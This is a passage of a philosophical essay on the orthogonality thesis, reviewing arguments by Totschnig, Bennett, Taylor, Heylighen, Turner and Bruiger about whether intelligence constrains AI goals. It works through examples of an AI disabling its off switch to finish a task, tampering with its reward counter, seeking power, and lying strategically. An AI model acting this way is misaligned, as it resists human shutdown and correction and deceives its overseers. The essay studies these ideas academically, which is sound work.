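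The first argument is that an AI's beliefs determine what its goal means. An AI that sets out to maximise the number of paperclips has to decide what counts as a paperclip. Drawing on the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether a paperclip-shaped object would still be a paperclip once the AI had used up all the paper in the world and everyone who might clip it. If the AI decides it would not, it has a reason to stop well before turning the universe into paperclips. Petersen suggests that designers might avoid the problem by specifying an exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. For example, the definition of a metre refers to the speed of light in a vacuum. Someone who inherited a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists no longer believe in, would have to decide what, if anything, the goal now required.

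This is a serious problem for designers who hope to settle an AI's behaviour permanently by choosing the right words. It is a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis, because an AI that revises its idea of a paperclip may end up with a goal its makers did not foresee, but nothing suggests that the new goal will be more benign. Goals can also be less ambiguous than the paperclip example. Some changes in theory, such as a slightly different definition of the metre, would barely affect the AI's behaviour.

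Totschnig's other reason is that an agent's beliefs determine whether it considers its goal valid. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value or principle. It would therefore accept a goal from people only if its own values supported that goal. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason itself, evolution or the individual will. Totschnig contends that on each of these views, an AI should be expected to change its original goal once it found values in the relevant source. He concludes that people need not fear a paperclip-maker, but also that they have no reason to hope they could keep a superintelligence under control.

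Totschnig's argument depends heavily on the claim that an AI would treat a goal without a supporting value as void. An AI could know that humans justify their goals by appeal to values and still pursue its own goal without such a justification. If the AI does judge its goal by a value, something must support that value in turn. Either this chain never ends, or it ends in something the AI accepts without further support, which would function as a final goal. In that case, Totschnig has shown that the goal designers write down may not be the AI's real final goal. This matters for alignment but is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. To refute the thesis, he would also need to show that there are certain values intelligent agents could not have at the end of the chain.

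In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) makes a similar point about design. She describes an AI that makes paperclips until it judges that there are enough, then turns to something more useful, because its top-level goal is to serve humanity. That goal never changes, yet many people would call the AI fully autonomous. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence as rigid as the standard paperclip maximizer, but she doubts that this difficulty proves none could exist.

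She also rejects the finality argument as a prediction about real systems. An agent would avoid an action that changes its goal only if it could foresee that effect, and no agent has a perfect model of the world, so it might change its goal by accident. Real systems also use shortcuts, such as accepting a good enough action when time is short, and a system that reasons this way might sometimes change its goal deliberately. Goal stability is therefore a matter of degree, and assessing it requires looking at how particular systems reason.

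Häggström reports a suggestion from Armstrong about where an AI's goals might end up if they can drift. Each starting goal would trace a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be an end point. If the moral realist is right, the only end point is the goal that objective morality prescribes. There might also be an intermediate number of end points. In that case, designers could not give a superintelligence any lasting goal they liked, but they could try to start it close to an end point that people would find acceptable.

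## What formal models of agents show

A formal model describes an agent by equations, so anyone can check whether its goal and its intelligence are separate parts. Many such models use the expected-utility rule from decision theory. The agent assigns a probability P to each possible outcome of each action, and its utility function U gives every outcome a number. For each action *a*, the agent calculates

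EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the largest total. Only P depends on the agent's beliefs, and only U depends on its goal.

### One machine with three goals

Suppose a machine can take three actions, and it knows exactly what each would produce.

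| Action | Paperclips | Stamps | Smaller of the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The machine chooses A if it values clips, B if it values stamps, and C if it values the smaller of the two counts. It makes the same predictions and runs the same search in each case, and an engineer could change its goal by editing a single line of code.

Better predictions help an agent whatever its goal. Suppose action A has a 60% chance of jamming the machine and producing nothing. Its expected yield is 0.4 × 10 = 4 clips, so a machine that values clips and knows about the jams will choose C and get 5. One that doesn't know about them will keep choosing A and average 4. Learning about the jams makes the machine more intelligent in Bostrom's sense without changing its goal.

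This separation depends on the machine having enough memory to learn everything relevant. Suppose it starts out ignorant and can learn only one production line. A clip-valuing machine will learn the clip line, and a stamp-valuing machine will learn the stamp line. If an engineer then swaps their utility functions, each will value a product it doesn't know how to make, because what it learned depended on its original goal. The machine that values the smaller of the two counts has a more serious problem, since it needs both lines and can learn only one.

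The possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis still holds, because a competent clip-maker and a competent stamp-maker can both exist. The no-extra-cost reading also holds, because a machine paid to make clips would fill its memory in the same way as one that wanted clips for their own sake, and a machine paid for the smaller count would be just as stuck. But an engineer can't change a finished machine's goal and expect it to stay equally competent.

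### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

AIXI, the idealised agent from which Armstrong's argument starts, has no memory limit. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed it, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how it works. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It rules out programs that its experience contradicts, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining environments, usually giving later rewards less weight.

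Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> × V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action after any history. The sum runs over all environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in each one, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

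If there were only two environments, with programs of two and four bits, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/16. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other would score 0.2 + 0.0125 = 0.2125. An agent with expected rewards of 0.4 and 1 would score 0.1 + 0.0625 = 0.1625, despite earning the maximum reward in the more complex environment.

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same programming language to calculate the weights. Leike and Hutter also describe AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to get as little reward as possible. Replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns one into the other, so scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high. The two agents predict and plan equally well but have opposite goals.

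The reward-minimising twin gets the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score, although it is as skilful as AIXI. The measure therefore depends on both an agent's skill and whether it pursues the reward being counted. Using the measure to test the orthogonality thesis would require scoring each agent by its own goal.

Armstrong writes that in the extreme theoretical case the thesis "seems trivially true", because AIXI can pursue any measurable goal. He adds that most goals are easy to translate into utilities. Even a moral rule can become a utility function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. This makes the result very general but also a little uninformative, since, as Armstrong notes, any agent that makes a finite number of decisions maximises some utility function. Being able to write one down for a system is therefore no evidence that the system has a goal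 in any interesting sense.

AIXI shows that excellent planning does not logically require one particular goal. Yudkowsky uses agents of this kind as counterexamples to the claim that all possible minds must end up wanting the same thing.

None of these models could be built as a working machine. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A program could approximate AIXI's choices more and more closely but never calculate them exactly. Related models that are computable are still far too slow. Yudkowsky reports that in early 2017, the latest designs for agents that can reason about their own successors needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n took 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> steps, one of size 5 would take about four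 billion steps, and one of size 10 would take a 309-digit number of steps.

Yudkowsky argues that a critic must now claim that researchers can make these designs efficient for some goals, such as protecting all sapient life, but not for others, such as making paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect this difference. His argument gives critics something to explain, but it is weak evidence for the orthogonality thesis, since nobody has made the designs efficient for any goal.

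The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high if the thesis covers efficient agents. He takes seriously the possibility that powerful, self-modifying systems could stably pursue only certain goals, perhaps just those defined directly by their sensory input. He thinks human values are much more likely than making paperclips to be among the goals such systems could not stably pursue. If human values are among them, the orthogonality thesis is false and the alignment problem is worse, because nobody could build a superintelligence that stably valued human welfare.

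### Bennett's objection

AIXI weights environments by the length of their programs, which depends on the programming language. Hutter's definition does not specify which universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, interprets them. Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can matter a great deal for AIXI, although it matters little for pure prediction, where changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors.

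Their proof shows that for any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from the policy will bring zero reward forever. In one version of the construction, AIXI gives about 99% of its belief to the environment with this punishment, so it expects at most about 0.0099 from disobeying. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy. AIXI never discovers its mistake, because an agent that obeys can't tell the environment with the punishment from an ordinary one.

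In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the foolish policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, and AIXI does worse than random guessing. More generally, some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum of the Legg-Hutter measure. Conversely, if the measure uses a suitably chosen machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Making the agent explore more can free it from the foolish policy, but it then has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward.

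In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (March 2025), Michael Timothy Bennett uses this dependence to argue that the thesis is false. He treats the universal machine as a form of embodiment, since it interprets everything AIXI does, and holds that every agent's performance depends on its body in the same way. He also argues that every body favours some goals over others, and concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent. Bennett (2023) had earlier used the name "computational dualism" for the mistake of treating software as separate from hardware, much as older dualists separated mind from matter.

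An agent's performance depends on what interprets its program, but the bad machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs impair AIXI's performance by giving it bad starting assumptions. An AIXI made of silicon and one made of valves would behave identically if they started with the same assumptions. Even if we call those assumptions a body, it doesn't follow that physical bodies have equally drastic effects.

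If Bennett is right, intelligence and success at a given goal both depend on the body. A fish's body suits some goals better than others, and so does the machine with room for one production line. To refute the possibility reading, Bennett would also have to find a goal that no body suits. But he says that every policy can be optimal with the right body, which presumably includes a policy of making paperclips.

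Bennett's argument is also compatible with the no-extra-difficulty reading. A body that is bad at making paperclips will be bad at it whether the agent wants them for their own sake or for payment. The argument would count against this reading only if some bodies hindered an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake but not one that worked for pay.

Bennett's argument counts against the claim that, for a given body, an agent's goal has no effect on its competence. His abstract defines the thesis in a similar way, as the claim that intelligence and goals are "independent". The paper's first version, which he posted a day before the second, called this the "strong" thesis. Bostrom's own claim is weaker.

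### Impossible goals and goals about the agent itself

For some goals, the expected-utility rule cannot rank actions. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No action can achieve this, so every action has the same utility. An agent with this goal might be a superb planner, but its actions wouldn't show this. An intractable goal, such as Yudkowsky's cryptographic one, can have almost the same effect.

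Goals that specify how the agent must think are another exception. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. An agent can't satisfy this goal by producing a result in the world, because the goal rules out the most natural way of pursuing that result, which is to value paperclips. Yudkowsky limits the thesis to goals about outcomes.

Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. This exclusion might seem to cover every goal about the physical world, because a machine pursuing such a goal is part of the world and its model of the world has to include itself. Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips that its camera and counting program register. A weak machine will raise that number by making paperclips, but a more capable one may find it easier to tamper with the counter, so greater intelligence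 appears to have changed its goal.

The machine's goal has not changed, however, because it was always maximising the reading on the counter, and making paperclips was only the best method it had found. Designers could instead define utility as the number of real paperclips predicted by the machine's present, undamaged model. A plan to tamper with the counter would then score badly, because the model would predict a false reading and no extra clips. Such a definition is hard to write precisely, and failures are likely in practice, but the difficulty lies in specifying the goal. Any agent also needs an accurate model of the world to achieve most things, so it has an instrumental reason to protect that model whether its goal is to produce clips, stamps or human happiness.

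Yudkowsky acknowledges that the simplest formulas leave open whether self-reflection could push all agents towards one goal. AIXI is of little help with this question because it calculates from outside its environment and has no body it could damage. Yudkowsky takes later work on agents that reason about their successors as a sign that self-reflection does not have this effect, because those designs still allow a free choice of utility function.

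### Agents that gain by changing their goals

The expected-utility rule assumes that other agents cannot see the agent's utility function U. If they can see it, they may respond to it, and the probability of an outcome then depends on U as well as on the action. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström work through cases in which an agent serves its present goal better by replacing it with another. They give three conditions that must usually hold: the agent expects the change to serve its present goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal.

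In one case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes its utility function so that any share below $80 would be terrible for it, the other will probably accept $20. But if both make this change, no split can satisfy them both, and they get nothing.

Agents would not necessarily converge on honesty, even though others prefer to deal with agents they can trust. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström give a counterexample in which an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if unsure. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the attacker knows that the AI can lie, it will stay unsure and raid the fields every time. If being left alone is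 worth 10 to the AI, a raid 7 and destruction 0, the AI that cannot lie averages 5, which is less than the 7 it would get if it were known to be able to lie.

Changing goals carries risks. Suppose a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to value both products equally. Later they meet a powerful AI whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the thumbtacks that peace would bring outweigh the loss of all paperclips. The original paperclip-maker had good reasons for each change, but it now wants to destroy paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first new goal forbid any later change that was bad by the standard of its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

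Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström expect the strongest pressure on AIs to change their goals in a very competitive world, where many AIs have the same technology, cannot coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each could gain an advantage by giving a little more weight to goals that influence other AIs in its favour. If this continued, the survivors would keep almost nothing of their original goals and might all end up with nearly the same one. Convergence caused by competition gives no reason to expect that the shared goal would be good for humans.

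In these cases intelligence does affect final goals, because a more intelligent agent will spot more opportunities to gain by changing them. The three writers accept, though, that the thesis fully applies to an AI far more powerful than everyone else, which doesn't need to please anyone. People also have the most reason to fear this kind of AI.

### What full generality costs

An agent that keeps its goal, its model of the world and its planner separate can take on a new goal without further training, but it must search for a plan every time it acts. If it can take any of three actions at each step and looks ten steps ahead, it has to compare 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences before each decision.

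Engineers often avoid this problem with model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns directly from rewards which actions tend to work. Once trained, it can choose an action almost immediately. It can also ignore anything in its surroundings that doesn't affect its reward. But if the reward changes, its habits may be useless, and it may lack the knowledge to form better ones. A clip-maker trained this way is like the machine with room for one production line, except that it has learned habits instead of facts.

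Practical systems may fall anywhere between the two designs. Specialised systems will usually need fewer resources to run, so full generality may be rare in practice. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require full generality, though, because an engineer who wants an equally good stamp-maker can train a new system from scratch. If making stamps is about as difficult as making clips, training should take about the same resources.

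### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on mathematical models of agents, denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs and values. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She therefore rejects both the view that goals are independent of intelligence and the view, which she calls diagonality, that all goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

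Taylor mainly argues against the claim that pairing an intelligence with a goal adds no extra difficulty, which she expresses in terms of program length. If the claim were true, the shortest program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal would be about as long as the program for the intelligence plus the program for the goal, with some fixed extra amount. She expects some pairings to need shorter programs, because a goal can reuse concepts the agent's mind already contains. Those pairings would be more natural and probably more common.

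This is plausible, but it may make little difference for ordinary goals in a very knowledgeable agent. An agent that understands offices already has the concepts of a paperclip and a stamp, so a goal about either would add only a short reference to that concept. The effect should be larger for a goal that uses concepts the agent has no other need for.

Taylor also argues from coherence. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and can end up with the original fruit and less money. An intelligent agent would presumably notice this and change its preferences, so very intelligent agents should have more consistent preferences than simple ones. Intelligence therefore constrains the form of goals, but an agent can want paperclips or human happiness with perfect consistency. Taylor accepts that consistency leaves the utility function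 open, which is why she also rejects diagonality.

Her argument from the duality of beliefs and values starts from the fact that the expected-utility rule multiplies probabilities by utilities. Suppose one bet pays 10 in one possible world, another pays 4 in a second world, and an agent gives these worlds probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The agent values the bets at 2.5 and 3, so it takes the second. Another agent thinks the worlds are equally likely, but cares half as much as the first agent about payoffs in the first world and one and a half times as much about payoffs in the second. It values the bets at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so it also takes the second. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by their choices, even though their beliefs and values differ.

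Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from coherence, and it seems to show less than she wants. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who tries to work out an AI's goal from its behaviour alone. But an engineer who wrote separate numbers for probability and utility could still change one without changing the other.

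Her most technical argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a betting market in which programs trade on whether each statement is true, and its probabilities become more consistent over time. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. Their probabilities can settle at many different values, but they shift before settling as the algorithm finds connections with other statements. If an agent represented its values in the same system, further thought would adjust them in a similar way without making them converge on one answer.

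Logical induction models limited reasoners better than AIXI in one respect: it describes an agent that hasn't yet worked out all the consequences of what it knows. It is still far too slow to use. It shows that one well-studied kind of reasoner lacks a clean division, but leaves open whether another design could have one. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from lying on the same line, but says she is unsure what question she is answering with this number. Even if she is right that they are that close, a superintelligence's values might not be good for people.

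### Heylighen's frame-problem argument

Heylighen thinks models of ideal agents are misleading because no physical system could do the calculations. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000<sup>500</sup> = 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers. The real world has no fixed list of moves or words, so the number of things that might happen next has no limit.

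A real agent therefore has to ignore almost everything. According to Heylighen, it can do this by using its values to pick out what is relevant, as he thinks living things do. Rules of thumb can shorten a search, but most suit only one kind of problem. The only widely applicable one he identifies is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly taking whichever next step looks best. Hill-climbing requires some way to judge the intermediate steps as well as the final result, so he expects an AI with one utility function and no other values to run into the frame problem.

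Heylighen applies the same reasoning to instrumental goals. A paperclip-maker that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and meteorites, and then how its remedies might interact. For example, replacing wood with metal would prevent termite damage but make rust a problem. He thinks the list would never end, however intelligent the machine was.

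There are too many possibilities for any agent to examine them all, whether its goal is kind or not, so this limit does not favour one goal over another. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining a minute fraction of the possible games, by estimating which positions are promising. A program can learn to make these estimates by playing games and seeing who wins. If its programmers instead rewarded it for losing all its pieces, it could learn to estimate which positions lead to that.

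A planner can likewise learn shortcuts suited to whatever goal it has. One that makes paperclips could learn to pay attention to the supply of wire, the price of steel and the mood of its human customers. These shortcuts would be full of values in Heylighen's sense, since they would direct its attention to what matters for making paperclips, but the values would not have to be human ones. Like a human factory manager, the planner would not need a complete list of obstacles, because it could deal with the likely ones and respond to others as they came up.

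Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about the effort that different goals require. Human writing contains many shortcuts that people worked out for their own purposes. A system with human-like aims could use them as they are, while a system with a strange goal might have to discover some of its own. Yet much of what people know about metals, markets and persuasion would help with almost any goal, as Yudkowsky's example of the paperclip-buying aliens suggests. Experiments are needed to show how far a system that learns from human text picks up human values along with the knowledge.

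### The power-seeking theorem

The formal models above mostly address whether an agent could have a given goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues ask what agents with different goals would have in common. Their theorem is the best-known attempt to prove a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent moving between states. The number of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as the average reward that an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, taken over many different reward functions. A state has high power if it is a good place to be for many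 different goals.

In a simple model, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, then choose one and stay there. It cares mainly about the long run, so only the reward of the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. In 6 of them the highest reward goes to being off, and in the other 18 it goes to one of the rooms. Staying on is therefore the best policy for three-quarters of the possible assignments. With 99 rooms, it would be the best policy for 99% of them.

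The theorem generalises this counting to cases where the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another. In the example, swapping the labels of "off" and any one room turns the single option of being off into one of the options the hallway offers. In such cases, the action with more options leads to at least as much power for most relabellings of the rewards. Under related conditions, that action is also optimal for most of them.

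Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every version of it made by moving the same rewards to different states, and count how many favour each action. "Most" refers to a majority in this count. They don't estimate which reward functions developers will choose. If a developer gives the highest reward to being off, the optimal agent will switch itself off, and the theorem is still true. Anyone using the theorem to predict how real systems will behave must also argue that those systems' goals resemble a fair sample of the rearranged versions, which is a form of the tendency reading.

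The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training rarely produces outside very small problems. The agent knows its surroundings and its reward function for certain, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, which is unsure what people want. "Power" here means access to options, so an agent in a maze seeks power by avoiding dead ends. An agent that keeps its options open might come into conflict with people who want to switch it off, but only if the model includes such people and gives the agent some way to resist them.

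The theorem adds very little evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Every finite decision process of this kind has an optimal policy for every reward function, so it follows without any counting that an ideal agent can have any goal the model can express.

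## Living things and the argument from self-maintenance

In the formal models, nothing happens to an agent that fails to reach its goal. Living things, however, die unless they constantly find food, get rid of waste and repair damage. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think this need for self-maintenance is why goals exist at all. If they are right, an agent that has to maintain itself could not have just any final goal.

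### How a cell keeps itself going

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the way living systems make themselves "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production. A cell takes in nutrients and uses them to build proteins and fats. Some of the fats become part of its membrane, which holds the proteins and other molecules close enough together to keep reacting and produce more membrane. A car factory, by contrast, is "allopoietic", because it makes cars while other firms make its walls and machines.

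The membrane also has to be selective, because a sealed membrane would starve the cell and a fully open one would let its contents drift away. Heylighen sees this selectivity as a primitive value system, since the membrane lets in substances that help the cell and keeps out or expels those that harm it.

A cell's existence is precarious, meaning that a lack of resources or a disturbance can easily stop the process that keeps it alive. A parked car, by contrast, can sit for months without fuel and still run once refueled. Rivers and flames also depend on a constant flow of matter or energy, but a river running dry does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal looks for water and a plant in dry soil grows deeper roots.

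Bacteria do something similar through chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is becoming scarcer or poison more concentrated, it changes direction, and it keeps doing so until conditions stop getting worse. Its movements divide its surroundings into better and worse places without the need for a map or any idea of what food is.

A thermostat also responds differently to different readings, but few people would say it values warmth. On this view, it differs from the bacterium because it will last equally well in a warm or cold room, while the bacterium will die if it keeps swimming the wrong way. The bacterium's distinction between good and bad therefore comes from its own needs, whereas the thermostat's comes from whoever set the dial.

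### The argument in five steps

Bruiger uses autopoiesis to argue against the orthogonality thesis. His argument has five steps:

1. A fully autonomous AI, which he calls an agent, would have to be autopoietic.
2. An autopoietic system has only one final goal, which is its own existence.
3. An agent's final goal therefore cannot vary freely.
4. A system that is not autopoietic has no goals of its own. Any goals it serves belong to its programmers.
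5. The orthogonality thesis is therefore false of agents, and it does not apply to tools, which have no final goals to combine with their intelligence.

Bruiger also says the thesis seems plausible because humans can reason abstractly and take up projects that have little to do with staying alive, which gives them the impression that an intelligent being can adopt any goal. He thinks Bostrom turned this unusual human freedom into a general principle about minds. In his view, humans are less free than they seem, since their bodies' needs still shape most of what they do.

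### The coffee-fetching robot

Bruiger's second step conflicts with Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The standard illustration, from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), is a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee. If the robot is intelligent enough, it will understand that it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody has built in a desire to survive.

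For Bruiger, this has the order of goals the wrong way round.

| | Russell's robot | Bruiger's autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee | The goal it pursues | A request it may accept or refuse |
| Staying in existence | Useful for fetching coffee | Its only final goal |
| Gaining resources | Useful for fetching coffee | Useful for staying in existence |

Bruiger thinks that if the robot is only a tool, it has no reason to protect itself. It has no concept of its own existence, and it will not defend its switch unless someone instructs it to. He says Russell's reasoning leaves out a step, because the robot would also need a "meta-goal" of letting nothing obstruct its task.

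Suppose the robot follows the expected-utility rule from the previous section and assigns 1 to the coffee arriving and 0 to anything else. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its expected utility is 0.9. Disabling the switch removes that risk but takes time, which creates a 2% chance that the café will close first. The expected utility is then 0.98, so the robot disables the switch. It does so only because it predicts that being switched off would prevent the coffee from arriving, and its calculation includes no value for existing or concept of death.

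The robot does have something like Bruiger's meta-goal, since it chooses whichever plan has the higher number. But it would need this rule to plan for any goal. Bruiger has a stronger argument if he means that many machines do not plan in this way. A coffee machine with a timer never compares plans. A robot might compare plans for crossing the road and never consider one that involves its switch. Russell's conclusion therefore holds for systems that can predict what the switch does, can act on it, and choose the best plan they find, but not for everything that has a task.

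The philosopher Maarten Boudry is also unconvinced by Russell's example. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he points out that after decades of improvement, chess computers far outstrip grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill alone does not produce a desire to survive. But it is weak evidence about Russell's robot, because a chess computer considers only moves on the board. A better test would be an experiment on a system that can reason about its own shutdown, which language models now make possible.

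A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when the battery runs low, so a tool can look after itself without being autopoietic. Its designers built in the behaviour, as Bruiger would expect. Russell claims that a good enough planner would work out for itself that it needs to charge.

Final and instrumental self-preservation can look identical until survival conflicts with the task. Suppose a faster robot offers to fetch the coffee if the first robot switches itself off. The first robot should accept if it values survival only as a means to coffee, but refuse if it values survival for its own sake. Bostrom expects this difference to matter for software, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine. For such agents, he argues, keeping the same goal is more fundamental than preserving a particular body or copy. Humans find this priority strange because survival is usually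 one of their final goals.

### Whether an agent must produce itself

The first step of Bruiger's argument can seem to succeed only because of how Bruiger defines "agent". Bostrom used the word more broadly, so a claim about Bruiger's agents does not contradict a claim about Bostrom's.

Bruiger's definition does mark a real difference between tools and agents. A tool carries out a command automatically, while an agent decides what the command means for it and whether to obey. A dog that ignores a whistle because it has found food is acting on a concern of its own, unlike a whistle-operated lamp that fails to light because it is broken. Anyone asking whether a machine could have concerns of its own has good reason to look at how living things came to have them.

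But Bruiger's main reason for requiring autopoiesis is that the only true agents we know are organisms. They all share an evolutionary history, so they are poor evidence about what every possible agent must be like. A person who had seen only birds and insects fly might conclude that flight requires flapping wings.

An animal that fools itself about the world will tend to die, so natural selection keeps its perceptions and goals roughly in touch with reality. Bruiger also argues that nothing does this for a machine with no stake in its own survival. If such a machine could not achieve a goal, it might just as well change the goal, or stimulate its own reward signal and ignore the world.

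Designers do face this problem, but survival is not the only possible solution. A planner that judges the future by its present goal has a reason not to swap that goal for an easier one, as Häggström argued about the paperclip-maker. If its goal concerns real paperclips, it also has a reason not to fool its own sensors. Survival is also an imperfect safeguard, since people depend on their bodies to live and still take drugs that make them feel good while damaging their health.

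### Whose goals a tool has

The fourth step, which assigns every tool's goals to its programmers, works well for a calculator but is harder to apply to a system that learns. The programmers of the key-collecting system described earlier did not want it to ignore the chests. But if it collects keys from many different starting positions, it passes Armstrong's rough test for having the goal of collecting keys.

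Bruiger could reply that the system only computes outputs from inputs, and that "goal" is a convenient way of speaking. This may be right about what goals are, but it does not help people predict what the system will do, and they will need another word for the outcome it keeps bringing about.

He acknowledges that this is "tricky" when nobody knows a system's program, as with a neural network. His open questions include when a program could acquire an objective that its programmers lack. His fourth step is therefore unsettled for neural networks, the most widely used kind of AI.

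Bruiger also writes that superintelligent tools could exist without being agents. He imagines people ordering Deep Blue, the chess computer, to improve its play by taking over the internet or making endless copies of itself. This could be catastrophic, he says, but humans would have made the insane decision. That seems a reasonable judgement about blame, but Bostrom could still count the same machine as an example of his thesis.

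### Animals that die for others

According to the second step, existing is the only final goal an autopoietic system can have. Several kinds of animal seem to contradict this. Pacific salmon swim upriver to breed and die soon afterwards. Most worker honeybees never reproduce, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) mention parents who risk their lives for their offspring and suicidal attacks by social insects as well-understood exceptions to the rule that self-preservation increases an animal's inclusive fitness, which counts both its own young and those it helps its relatives to raise.

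The salmon is the weakest of these counterexamples. It presumably does not know that breeding will kill it, so its death may not show what it was aiming at. A machine can also wear itself out without aiming to break.

Bruiger offers another answer in a footnote. He writes that replication need not be treated as a goal, because it is only a condition for metabolism to continue. On this view, the salmon's death still serves existence, since metabolism continues in its young. A bee's death serves the colony in the same way.

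Biologists have reasons to treat groups as units. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) describes a simulated ecosystem in which species adapted under selection. Groups of three to nine species came to act as single evolutionary units, except when mutation rates were close to the highest the system could tolerate. The simulated species did not maintain bodies as cells do, so the result is not evidence about autopoiesis, but it does suggest that what persists need not be an individual.

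However, the footnote saves the second step only by changing the final goal from the agent's own existence to the existence of its descendants, its colony or metabolism in general. The problem is worse for software. Bostrom suggests that a population of programs that freely swap memories and skills might be better divided into individual agents by their final values than by their bodies. A succession of paperclip-making programs could then count as one agent that preserves itself by continuing to want paperclips. If "its own existence" can mean this, the argument rules out almost no final goals.

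Human self-sacrifice is a clearer counterexample, because people can know that they will die. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends does not expect to benefit. He may well have cared about them because evolution gave him feelings that usually helped his relatives, and these feelings misfired. But that does not show that he was secretly trying to preserve himself. Since the second step covers every autopoietic system, one real case of this kind refutes it.

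Bruiger could claim only that living things usually put their own existence first, which is plausible. But the third step would then no longer follow, because the weaker claim allows exceptions.

### What self-maintaining creatures value

Even creatures that protect their own lives value very different things. Humans need oxygen, which kills some bacteria. A bat listens for insects that a cow would ignore. Bruiger can reply that these goals are instrumental, because air and insects matter only for keeping an organism alive.

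Heylighen also starts from autopoiesis, but his account of values makes this reply difficult. He relies on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, an internal mechanism that stands in for natural selection by rejecting bad actions before they kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it.

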